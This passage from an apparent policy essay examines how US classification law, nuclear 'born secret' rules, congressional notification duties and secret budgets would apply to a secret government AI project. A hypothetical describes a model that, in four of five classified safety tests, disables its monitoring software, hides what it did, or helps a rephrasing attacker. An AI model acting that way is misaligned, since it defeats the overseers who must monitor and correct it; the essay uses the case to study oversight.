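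Bush later defended the release, according to JURIST's *Libby says Bush leak authorizations did not include Plame identity* (2006). Libby's lawyers said the permission had not covered the identity of Wilson's wife, Valerie Plame, who worked for the CIA. A jury convicted Libby in 2007 of lying to investigators and obstructing justice, but nobody was charged with disclosing the estimate. If Addington was right, the president's permission had made that disclosure lawful.

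Since 2013, Congress has required officials to notify the intelligence committees before releasing classified intelligence they have approved for the media. This would make it harder to hide another release like Libby's from Congress. But the notices are apparently classified, so a committee member who receives one cannot simply use it to correct a misleading story.

A president who follows the procedure can still release records selectively. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, Trump declassified a set of records from Crossfire Hurricane, the FBI's investigation of possible links between his 2016 campaign and Russia. He issued a written memorandum after a review and accepted the deletions the FBI requested. The reviewers' job was to look for information that would do harm if released, not to judge whether the records gave a fair picture of the investigation. The memorandum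 also did not guarantee publication, and Trump issued another in March 2025 to get the records released.

Directors of national intelligence have since played a larger role in such releases. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, published documents that she said proved Obama's officials had manufactured intelligence about Russia's part in the 2016 election. Obama's office rejected the accusation. CIA officials had reportedly wanted to keep more of one document secret.

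In June 2026 Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, acting director. Trump said he had told Pulte, "You can declassify whatever you want," and indicated that this included records about the 2020 election, according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026). House Democrats warned Pulte not to release election records selectively. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) feared that careless releases could ruin hacking tools, damage foreign relationships or get people killed. A White House official told Reuters that Trump was committed to sharing as much information with the public as possible.

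### Why presidents need this power

That defence has some merit. Agencies have their own reasons to keep things secret, and voters can hold a president responsible for a decision more easily than they can an anonymous reviewer. In 2009 Obama released four Justice Department memoranda that had approved the CIA's harsh interrogation methods. If the CIA had been able to veto the release, it could have hidden evidence about its own conduct.

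Presidents also sometimes need to act within days. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden declassified intelligence about its plans to warn allies and undermine Russian pretexts for war. He released only part of the intelligence behind those warnings. Releasing all of it could have exposed the sources, and CIA director William Burns said that officials had calibrated the releases carefully to protect them. A rule that required presidents to publish all the evidence or none would have prevented this partial release.

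Almost every release of intelligence is partial, so it matters whether the withheld part contradicts what the public has been told. Only someone with access to the withheld part can check. A president could act quickly and still give the intelligence committees the full documents the same day, so the need for speed is a poor reason to keep contrary evidence from them.

### Hypothetical: one published AI safety test

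Suppose the government runs five classified safety tests on a model that a secret project plans to use. In one, the model refuses every request to help attack a power grid. In the other four, it disables its monitoring software, hides what it has done, or helps an attacker who phrases the request differently. The president reads the first result in a televised speech, declassifies the report on that test, and says the project is safe.

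The engineers who ran the other tests know that this is misleading, but could go to prison for saying why. A journalist could request the remaining reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the speech would not help the request much. The Second Circuit described an earlier case in which a CIA director had read extracts from some records to Congress, and the person who sued won only confirmation that those records existed. The government might similarly acknowledge the published test and refuse to say whether there were others.

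If the company that built the model had found the same faults in its own tests, it could publish the results, because the government ordinarily cannot classify them. But the company might hesitate to embarrass an important customer.

The president might not need to act in bad faith. A report that a model failed a test may show an enemy how to make it fail again, while a report that it passed may reveal little of use. Officials who honestly applied the ordinary rules could therefore release the passing report and withhold the other four.

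## Nuclear secrecy, which rests on a statute

Congress set the rules for nuclear secrets in the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, and gave officials other than the president the power to decide what the public may see. This makes it harder for a president to disclose one helpful report about nuclear weapons and keep the unhelpful ones secret than it would be with most other secrets.

### Secret from the moment it exists

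Physicists kept nuclear research secret before the government asked them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began urging colleagues to withhold papers on uranium fission, and by mid-1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing such papers before publication. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) reports that one withheld paper showed graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties incorrectly, gave up on it, and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water, for key experiments.

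The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, put this secrecy under army control. The secrecy may have been meant to prevent interference with the project as well as to keep the enemy ignorant. Kenneth Nichols, deputy to General Leslie Groves, who led the project, recalled telling the secretary of the Air Force in 1950 that nobody could repeat it in peacetime. In particular, nobody could establish "the degree of secrecy that is essential to avoid interference". Quist suspects that avoiding interference was one reason Groves had been so strict.

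After the war, many of the Manhattan Project's scientists lobbied against permanent secrecy. *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (Wellerstein, 2022) describes how Senator Brien McMahon first drafted a bill that would have left basic nuclear science open. Then General Leslie Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, and McMahon's committee rewrote the bill around a new category of secrets called Restricted Data.

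The 1954 act, which is still in force, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
- the production of special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category under the act's procedure. Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it is created, unlike other government information, which is open until an official classifies it. This applies no matter who creates the data. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from library books would have created Restricted Data, and might have no right to keep the notes without a clearance.

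Congress made the definition this broad because, as McMahon explained, the agency in charge could narrow the scope of the secrecy but not enlarge it. A president can add a subject to the executive order on classification overnight, but only Congress can add one to the statute's list.

In practice, someone has to decide what the definition covers, so the category is less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt. If private researchers produced the information without a government contract, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can make that decision. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce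 that the decision has been made. The department first used this power in June 2001, for a laser process that could enrich uranium.

### How information leaves the category

The 1946 act gave control of nuclear secrets to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians. The Energy Department has since inherited most of that role. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets out the procedure for releasing Restricted Data:

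1. The Energy Department reviews the data continuously. It must declassify whatever it finds that people could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".
2. If the data relate mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the armed forces deploy them, the Energy and Defense departments have to make the decision together. They ask whether publication would create an "unreasonable risk".
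3. If the two departments disagree, the president decides.

The departments can also agree to move data about military use into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, but military staff can see it with their ordinary clearances. Since 2013 the departments have been able to move weapon design information back into the Restricted Data category.

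### What a determined president could do

Prosecutors accused Donald Trump of keeping a document about American nuclear weapons at Mar-a-Lago. The Japan Times (2023) reported that, according to security experts, it was the only one of the 31 documents in the indictment that Trump could not have declassified on his own authority even while he was president. "There's nothing that says the president can make that decision," said a former official in the Inquirer's *Trump lacked power to declassify secret nuclear arms document, experts say*. The case ended before any court ruled on the question.

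The text of the act supports the experts. It gives the president specific jobs, such as settling disagreements between the two departments and approving the sharing of data with allies, and Wellerstein infers that Congress did not mean to add a general power to declassify. A clause that Congress has since repealed also supports them. From 1992 to 1994, the president could publish data about the nuclear stockpile "notwithstanding any other law" if the United States and the former Soviet republics reached a reciprocal agreement. Congress would not have needed to grant this power if presidents could already publish what they liked, although it may just have wanted to remove any doubt.

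A president could still claim a constitutional power to override the act, but would have a fairly weak case for openly defying it. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress "could certainly" require new classification procedures or establish its own, subject to any limits from executive privilege. But if the president had already released the information, a court ruling would come too late to make it secret again.

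A president who can dismiss the officials who decide on declassification has less need to defy the act. The president could remove the original commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and since 1977 its power to declassify has belonged to an energy secretary whom the president can dismiss for any reason. To release weapon design data, a president needs only a cooperative energy secretary. To release data about military use, a president needs the support of either the energy secretary or the defence secretary, because the president decides when the two disagree. If both refuse, the president can replace one of them.

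This still takes longer than releasing the information in a tweet. A replacement would have to make a formal finding about the risk, and the officials who had refused could tell Congress why. The act is a real obstacle to a president who acts on impulse or in private, but probably not to one who is willing to lose a cabinet member.

The detailed rules are even easier to change than the people. In April 2025 Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates on many of their energy regulations. In a rule of May 29, the Department of Energy (2026) set its nuclear classification rules to expire after five years unless the secretary extends them, and called the president's directive "an independent and sufficient justification". The change was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless serious objections led the department to withdraw it. If the rules expired, the act would remain, but some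 safeguards that exist only in the rules would lapse, including one that forbids officials to use Restricted Data to conceal violations of law.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress also gave itself a way to oversee the nuclear program. The 1946 act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The 1954 act extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. The agencies had to volunteer information, so the committee did not have to guess what to ask.

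Most joint committees only study a subject, but this one could also send bills to both chambers, so the members who knew the secrets also wrote the nuclear laws. The committee also influenced the largest decisions. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, who by then chaired the committee and so oversaw the program, urged President Truman to go ahead, and Truman ordered the work in January 1950. Other advisers wanted the bomb too, so McMahon may not have changed the outcome.

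Critics came to think the committee was too close to the program. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in their 1963 book *Government of the Atom* that it had become a partner in making nuclear policy, which blurred the line between Congress and the executive. Others objected that the committee promoted nuclear power when it was supposed to be asking whether reactors were safe. Quist, drawing on a history of the Eisenhower years, writes that the committee and the industry pushed to release reactor information knowing this would help nuclear weapons spread. Other members of Congress could not easily object because they did not know the secrets.

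In 1974 Congress separated the regulation of reactors from their promotion, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among ordinary committees. The agencies must still keep those committees informed, and one of the act's purposes in the U.S. Code is still to enable Congress "to be currently informed."

A president would have found it very hard to hide a nuclear project from the committee, whose 18 legislators had a legal right to know about it and the power to write its budget laws. But the committee's history also gives reason to doubt its independence, because members who spend years inside a secret program and gain influence from it have reasons to want it to grow. A similar committee for AI could have the same problem.

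### *United States v. Progressive*

Private citizens have usually agreed when the government has asked them to keep nuclear information secret. In March 1950, at the commission's request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped their own research on uranium centrifuges when the commission asked them to.

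In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", in which the antiwar activist Howard Morland described the design principle behind hydrogen bombs. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that the secrecy mostly kept citizens out of debates about nuclear weapons. The government argued that the information was Restricted Data wherever he had found it, and President Carter approved a lawsuit to stop publication.

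American courts presume that an order forbidding publication, known as a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, thought that Morland's article met this test. He believed that the article, though not a set of building instructions, might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, and he feared that a mistake could end in nuclear war. He also stressed that a specific statute covered this information, whereas no statute had authorised the government to stop the Pentagon Papers. In March he issued a preliminary injunction, which kept the article out of print for about six months.

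The government's case then weakened. According to Wellerstein, its lawyers struggled to connect general drawings of a weapon with any particular future harm, and Morland's side showed persuasively that he had used unclassified sources. During the proceedings, the government also accidentally released a good deal of classified information. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Chuck Hansen, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government, which had more or less confirmed that Morland was right by suing, dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

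Wellerstein writes that the appeal judges seemed to lean towards thinking the "born secret" rule might be unconstitutional, but they never ruled. No higher court has since decided whether the government may punish or silence a private person for publishing Restricted Data they had worked out independently. Warren's injunction does not bind other courts. It is the only one the government has ever won against an uncooperative publisher of Restricted Data, and officials have generally avoided testing the question again.

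### Classifying AI research in the same way

The National Security Agency once tried to extend this model to cryptography through voluntary agreements with researchers rather than a new law, according to the philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Quist cites. For AI, Mark and Scher (2025) examine what a law would require in *Governing AI R&D*. Alex Mark works with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both AI safety organizations. Under the scheme they discuss, Congress would let certain agencies classify sensitive kinds of AI research, even if the government had not funded it. Anyone who published that research would face penalties like those for revealing other secrets. Mark and Scher call the approach sound but do not say that Congress should make it a priority.

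Mark and Scher argue that no agency has this power now. Courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act lets presidents direct industrial supplies to national defence, but it is about securing resources, not suppressing research. They are probably right about private research, but a president can already classify AI research that the government owns, controls or commissions. A secret government AI project therefore does not need a new statute, though one would matter to everyone outside the project.

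Those outsiders could invoke the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think it probably protects research papers and the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint and to demand evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government would probably do better with proof that a particular method makes a dangerous attack possible than with a general argument about superintelligence. In a 2024 report for the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI suggested considering a narrower ban, on publishing the weights of powerful models. If Mark and Scher are right about weights, that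 ban would be easier to defend than one on publishing research.

Congress would also have to define what is secret, which is harder for AI than for bombs. In 1946 it tried to separate basic nuclear science from its applications, could not find a workable line, and made nearly all of it secret. It loosened the rules eight years later, partly because companies needed the information to build power stations. In AI, a technique that makes a model better at breaking into computers may also make it better at fixing them, and many companies and universities already use such techniques. Enforcement would be harder too, because a country that learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, while someone who learns a better training method may need only computers.

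| | Classification by executive order | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides what is secret** | The president, and officials with authority from the president | Congress, by definition; the Energy Department applies it |
| **Who can undo it** | The president alone, or the responsible officials | The Energy Department, jointly with Defense for military use; the president if they disagree |
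| **What Congress learns** | What separate laws require agencies to report | The responsible committees must be "fully and currently informed" |
| **Private researchers** | Affected only if the government owns, controls or commissioned the information | All affected, although no appeals court has approved this |

An AI law with the same features would take some power from the president and give the government more power over everyone else. Suppose again that a model has passed one classified safety test and failed four. A president who wanted to publish only the successful result would first need the responsible agency to find that releasing it was safe. If Congress gave that decision to commissioners protected against dismissal, as it did in 1946, they might refuse. However, the Supreme Court has since narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way. The committees would also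 have a right to all five results.

But a "born secret" law could also cover the developer's own tests of its model, which it can usually publish now. The results could become secret as soon as its engineers wrote them down, and so could the work of a university researcher who had never heard of the project. This would prevent some of the people best placed to contradict the president from disclosing what they found.

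Congress could try to exempt safety findings from classification. The Energy Department's rules already bar officials from classifying information that bears "solely" on public or worker health and safety. A report on how a model disabled its monitoring software might not qualify, because it could also help an attacker.

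## What Congress must be told about secret programs

The Atomic Energy Act requires agencies to keep certain committees informed about nuclear work, even if nobody asks. No single rule requires this for other secrets. Who in Congress hears about a secret activity, and how soon, depends on whether the government treats it as intelligence gathering, covert action, a military operation or a special access program. Congress wrote these categories with spies, coups and aircraft in mind, and a project to build an AI model could fall into several of them or none.

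### Intelligence and covert action

Until the 1970s Congress largely left the intelligence agencies alone. When President Eisenhower had the CIA organise the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953, no law required him to inform Congress (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). That changed after the press exposed secret operations in Southeast Asia and CIA surveillance of antiwar activists at home. In 1974 Congress barred spending on a covert action unless the president had found it important to national security. The Senate and House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977.

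Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. The law expressly does not require the committees' approval. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities, but this requirement is unlikely to work well if the president ordered them.

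Agency heads have a similar duty under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. They must report significant plans and failures in writing and, if either committee asks, explain the legal basis for an activity. But these duties apply only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters".

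Agencies also have much discretion over what counts as significant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a 2017 directive lets each agency decide which of its activities it must report, and generally gives it 14 days from that decision to notify Congress. For especially sensitive matters, officials sometimes brief only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, known as the Four Corners. No statute provides for this practice, but the committees have reportedly accepted it.

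The rules for covert action are stricter. Covert action is government activity to influence conditions abroad in which the US role is meant to stay hidden, such as using an AI model to run a fake local news site in another country. Before it starts, the president must make a finding, a written determination that the operation is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets several conditions:

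- The finding must name every agency that will fund the operation or play a significant part in it, and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will do so too.
- It cannot approve anything that has already happened. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at once and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
- It cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or any statute.

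The same law bans covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

Normally the president must send the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may send it only to the Gang of Eight: the Democratic and Republican leaders of each chamber and of each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction, and must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days the president must either show the finding to both full committees or explain again why not, and can keep renewing the restriction this way.

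A president can also give no advance notice, provided he or she informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains why. Congress passed these rules in 1991, after President Reagan concealed his 1985 and 1986 findings on arms sales to Iran, but it did not define "timely". President George H. W. Bush had told the Senate committee in 1989 that he expected to give notice within a few days, and that if he waited longer he would rely on his constitutional powers.

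### Operations that count as military

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, a term that no statute defines. The legislators who negotiated the 1991 law described them as operations under a US military commander, connected to ongoing or expected hostilities, in which the overall American role is apparent or will be acknowledged. Individual parts of such an operation can still be secret. The Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, together called the defence committees, oversee these activities, and the Defense Department usually notifies them afterwards.

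The exception gives officials a reason to describe an operation as military. In 2009 a House report complained that the Pentagon was labelling secret intelligence gathering as battlefield preparation wherever "the slightest nexus" to a theoretical future operation might exist. The intelligence committees often did not hear about these activities.

Congress has since widened the exception. In 2018 it declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace are traditional military activities, partly because the Defense Department had struggled for years to get them approved. If the CIA used an AI model to break into a foreign power grid as a covert action, the president would normally have to notify Congress first. If the military's Cyber Command did it, the secretary of defense would have up to 48 hours after the attack to notify the defence committees in writing.

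### Special access and waived programs

A special access program is a way of protecting a secret rather than a type of operation, so it needs no finding. Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Department cannot start one until 30 days after notifying the defence committees. The law also required yearly reports with a short description of each program, its milestones and its costs, but according to a note in the code, this requirement ended on December 31, 2021.

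The secretary of defense can leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. At most twelve legislators hold those posts, counting the two appropriations subcommittees on defence. A program handled this way is called a waived program. The waiver covers only what goes into reports. The text does not let the secretary skip the first notice or the 30-day wait, but it also does not specify how much that notice must reveal.

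Intelligence agencies have their own version, called controlled access programs. Since 2022 an agency has had to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees, and the party leaders of both chambers, before it creates such a program or any compartment within one. For programs created since December 2024, it also cannot spend intelligence funds until it has given that notice. The director of national intelligence must brief the same people on every program at least twice a year, and the law contains no waiver.

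| Activity | Who must be informed | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence activity other than covert action** | Both intelligence committees | Currently, and in advance if significant | Written for significant plans and failures |
| **Covert action** | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts, with exceptions | Written finding |
| **Restricted covert action** | Gang of Eight | Before it starts, with exceptions | Written finding and reasons; review every 180 days |
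| **Sensitive military or cyber operation** | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Written notice |
| **Defense special access program** | Defence committees | 30 days before it starts | Notice, with no set contents |
| **Waived Defense program: details left out of reports** | Chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees | No stated deadline | The omitted details and the reason |
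| **Intelligence agency's controlled access program** | Intelligence and appropriations committees; four party leaders | Before it is created | Notice, twice-yearly briefings and an annual list |

### Where an AI project would fit

Training a model is research. The model does not influence anything abroad until somebody uses it, so training it is not covert action and needs no presidential finding. What Congress would learn about the project depends mainly on who runs it.

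If the Defense Department ran a secret AI project as a special access program, the defence committees would get 30 days' notice. If the department classified it Top Secret with no special access list, that rule would not apply, and Congress might see little more than a line in a budget request. The committees could still ask questions, but only if members knew there was something to ask about. Under the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, neither the secretary of defense nor the director of national intelligence may limit the defence committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. The department must also report every quarter on cyber capabilities it develops as weapons. That requirement might cover a model built for hacking, but probably not a general-purpose one.

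An intelligence agency would have to report the project if it counted as an "intelligence activity". A model that the NSA trained to sort intercepted messages would probably count. But the code does not fully define the term, and an agency could argue that a general-purpose model was just office technology. Creating a controlled access program would remove most of this doubt, because the notice rule for those programs applies whatever the program does. So Congress has a clearer right to hear about an AI project that an agency puts in a controlled access program than about one it treats as ordinary classified research.

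The rules for the Energy Department would depend on which part of it was in charge. Its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, reports special access programs to the defence committees. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, the agency's administrator can waive even the advance notice and waiting period, and inform only the committees' chairs and senior minority members. Special access programs elsewhere in the department fall under another section of the U.S. Code, which also requires 30 days' notice, but to a larger group that includes party leaders and the main oversight committee of each chamber. That section also allows a waiver, but using it conceals little because the same committees must still receive the information.

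A president might try to avoid all these agencies by running the project from the White House. Congress anticipated something like this in 2022 with *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, a section of the U.S. Code that applies to special access programs and "any similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", including one set up at the president's direction. The four party leaders must get notice 30 days before the program starts and a briefing before anyone spends money on it, and neither requirement can be waived. This is the best protection in the code against a secret project run by the president's staff, although it informs only four people, two of whom may belong to the president's party.

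If a private contractor did the work, the agency that hired it would have to inform Congress, because the intelligence rules expressly cover activities "carried out for or on behalf of" an agency. The contractor would not have to report to Congress, and under the 2026 contracting order it would have to tell the administration about any request it received from Congress. Its staff would have some protection, because secrecy agreements for outsiders who work on intelligence activities must state that they do not forbid disclosures to Congress.

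These laws have two large gaps. First, they may not cover a company's own research. If a president persuaded a chief executive to build a model at the company's expense and let a few White House officials direct its use, there might be no government program to report until an agency became involved. Second, the special access laws require notice when a program begins and when its classification changes, but not when its purpose changes. Officials could tell the defence committees about a tool for finding software flaws, and two years later the same program could be running a model able to plan military operations. The department would not have to notify the committees again under the special access law, though rising costs might prompt them to ask questions.

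None of these reporting duties comes with a penalty for officials who ignore it.

### What informed members can do

Members of Congress need no security clearance, but their staff do. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes the rules for both. Representatives, unlike senators, must swear an oath not to disclose classified information without authorisation. A representative may have two personal aides with clearances, but neither may see compartmented intelligence. A representative who wanted help understanding a compartmented AI project would have to rely on committee staff, if officials had given any of them access.

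In July 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, and a few other legislators on the NSA's warrantless surveillance program and forbade them to discuss it with staff. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, Rockefeller said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without advice. The surveillance continued, and the public learned about it from *The New York Times* more than two years later. Eight legislators with no technical advisers would probably find an AI model's test results at least as hard to assess as the surveillance program.

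Members who do understand a secret cannot freely consult colleagues. The chair of the House intelligence committee decides, in consultation with its senior minority member, whether other representatives may see the committee's secrets. The committee may limit them to a briefing, bar them from taking notes or bringing aides, and restrict access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee's rules are more generous and allow access by any representative who asks and has a need to know.

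A more drastic option is for members to disclose secrets in Congress. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody outside Congress may question them about what they say in either chamber. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel convened a night meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers and put the rest in the record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging to have a private company publish the papers.

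A senator could therefore describe a secret AI project on the Senate floor without risking prosecution for the speech. Giving the same text to a reporter would be much riskier. The Senate could still censure or expel the speaker, and the administration might stop sharing secrets with the whole committee. Members have generally been more cautious than Gravel. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned on the floor that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he did not describe the interpretation. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

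Senators can also act together to publish secrets. Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate intelligence committee, lets the committee vote to release them. The committee must consult both party leaders before it notifies the president. If the president objects, according to the Congressional Research Service, the full Senate debates the release in closed session. It can approve the release, refuse it, or send all or part of the question back to the committee for a final decision.

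The Senate appears never to have used this procedure to publish something a president wanted to keep secret. In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to release the summary of its report on CIA torture, but asked President Obama to declassify it and then spent eight months negotiating over deletions. The procedure also covers only information the intelligence committee holds. If the heads of the Armed Services Committee learned about an AI project because it was a waived Defense program, they could not use the procedure to publish what they knew.

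### Recent disputes over access

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions guide the executive branch, had written a classified opinion defending the strikes. Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September and October asking for the orders and legal basis for the strikes. They published their letters at the end of October because they had not received what they asked for.

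That same week, officials briefed a group of Republican senators on the strikes and left out the Democrats. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, called this indefensible. The administration let members of both parties read the opinion in November, about two months after the campaign began and after more than a dozen strikes. Treating the strikes as military probably weakened the senators' position, because the law gives the intelligence committees the right to see an operation's legal basis on request only for intelligence activities and covert action.

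Congress eventually applied some pressure through its annual defence law, passed in December 2025, which withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the Armed Services committees unedited video of the strikes. Both parties supported the law, and members knew what to demand because the strikes were public knowledge.

The problem seems to have spread since then. In *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) reported on November 3 that the flow of intelligence to Congress about Iran and other threats had slowed, and at times stopped, during Trump's second term. Their sources were eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. If this is right, even the committees with the strongest legal right to be informed cannot count on prompt information about a country the United States went to war with this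 year.

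## Secret budgets and money raised outside Congress

Committees that get no answers about a secret project can still refuse to fund it. Under the Constitution, nobody may withdraw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law, and most defence research money expires after two years. A president can veto a law that forbids a project, but not a refusal to fund it. This power is hard to use against a single project, however, because Congress funds secret programs through enormous bills. A senator who objected to one AI project would have to vote against the whole defence budget unless enough colleagues agreed to amend the bill.

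### How secret spending fits the Constitution

The same clause requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of public money "from time to time". As early as 1790, Congress allowed some secrecy by giving President Washington a fund for diplomacy and letting him decide which payments to itemise.

Today Congress puts the details of secret spending in classified annexes, which members can read in secure rooms. *Senate Report 119-51*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill, has such an annex. Intelligence authorisation laws give legal force to a secret table of amounts by referring to it. In the fiscal 2026 defence spending agreement, the Senate Appropriations Committee listed classified annexes among the documents that define the programs Congress has funded.

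The public versions of other budgets hide much of the secret funding. The Air Force's budget, for example, includes tens of billions of dollars that go to other agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets other agencies transfer money to the CIA despite the usual restrictions on moving funds. It also lets the CIA's director account for confidential spending with only a signed certificate.

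Since 1985, Congress has let intelligence agencies spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if it specifically authorised that activity, which normally means that a formal budget request identified both the activity and the amount. The exceptions are the CIA's contingency reserve and urgent, unforeseen needs, and the agency must notify Congress when it uses either. An agency may not spend money on anything for which Congress has denied funds. Since 1991, agencies have also had to report any activities they pay for with money from outside Congress.

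This rule is fairly strong for an AI project that counts as intelligence. But the committees might learn little about what a model could do from an entry for "advanced computing". The director of national intelligence prepares the national intelligence budget and can ask to move money within it. The director, Jay Clayton, has also run AI policy at the White House since October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

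The government publishes only two totals for intelligence spending. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and most other national intelligence work, and the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the national program and $27.8 billion for the military one in fiscal 2025, or $101.1 billion together, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. The military program received $30.9 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). A 2007 law requires publication of the national total. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no statute requires publication of the military total, but the Defense Department releases it anyway. Congress has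 debated publishing a figure for each of the 18 intelligence agencies but has never required it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends*.

The fiscal 2027 requests show how little these totals reveal. The national request stayed at $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The military request rose from $33.6 billion to $50 billion. The only explanation in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name), is that the total matches the secretary's "strategic priorities". Nobody outside the classified process can tell whether any of the extra $16.4 billion is for AI.

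### *United States v. Richardson*

In 1967 a taxpayer named William Richardson asked the Government Printing Office for the accounts that the Constitution requires. The Treasury sent him its regular statement of receipts and spending. Richardson asked whether the CIA Act cast doubt on that statement, and how he could find out more about the CIA's spending. Officials said they had nothing else to give him. He sued to stop the Treasury from presenting the statement as a proper account, arguing that it was "a fraudulent document" as long as the CIA's spending stayed secret.

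A trial judge dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Richardson could not sue. An earlier ruling let taxpayers challenge a use of the taxing and spending power that broke a specific constitutional limit on it, but Chief Justice Warren Burger held that Richardson was instead challenging the rules for the CIA's bookkeeping. Richardson also said he could not vote intelligently without the figures. Burger replied that every other citizen had the same complaint, and that a plaintiff must have a concrete injury of their own to sue.

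Burger conceded that this might leave nobody able to sue, but he took that as evidence that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and the voters. The Court never decided whether secret budgets are constitutional. A citizen who suspected that the Treasury's accounts concealed an AI project would probably lose in the same way, and would have to persuade voters to care about a program the government had not acknowledged.

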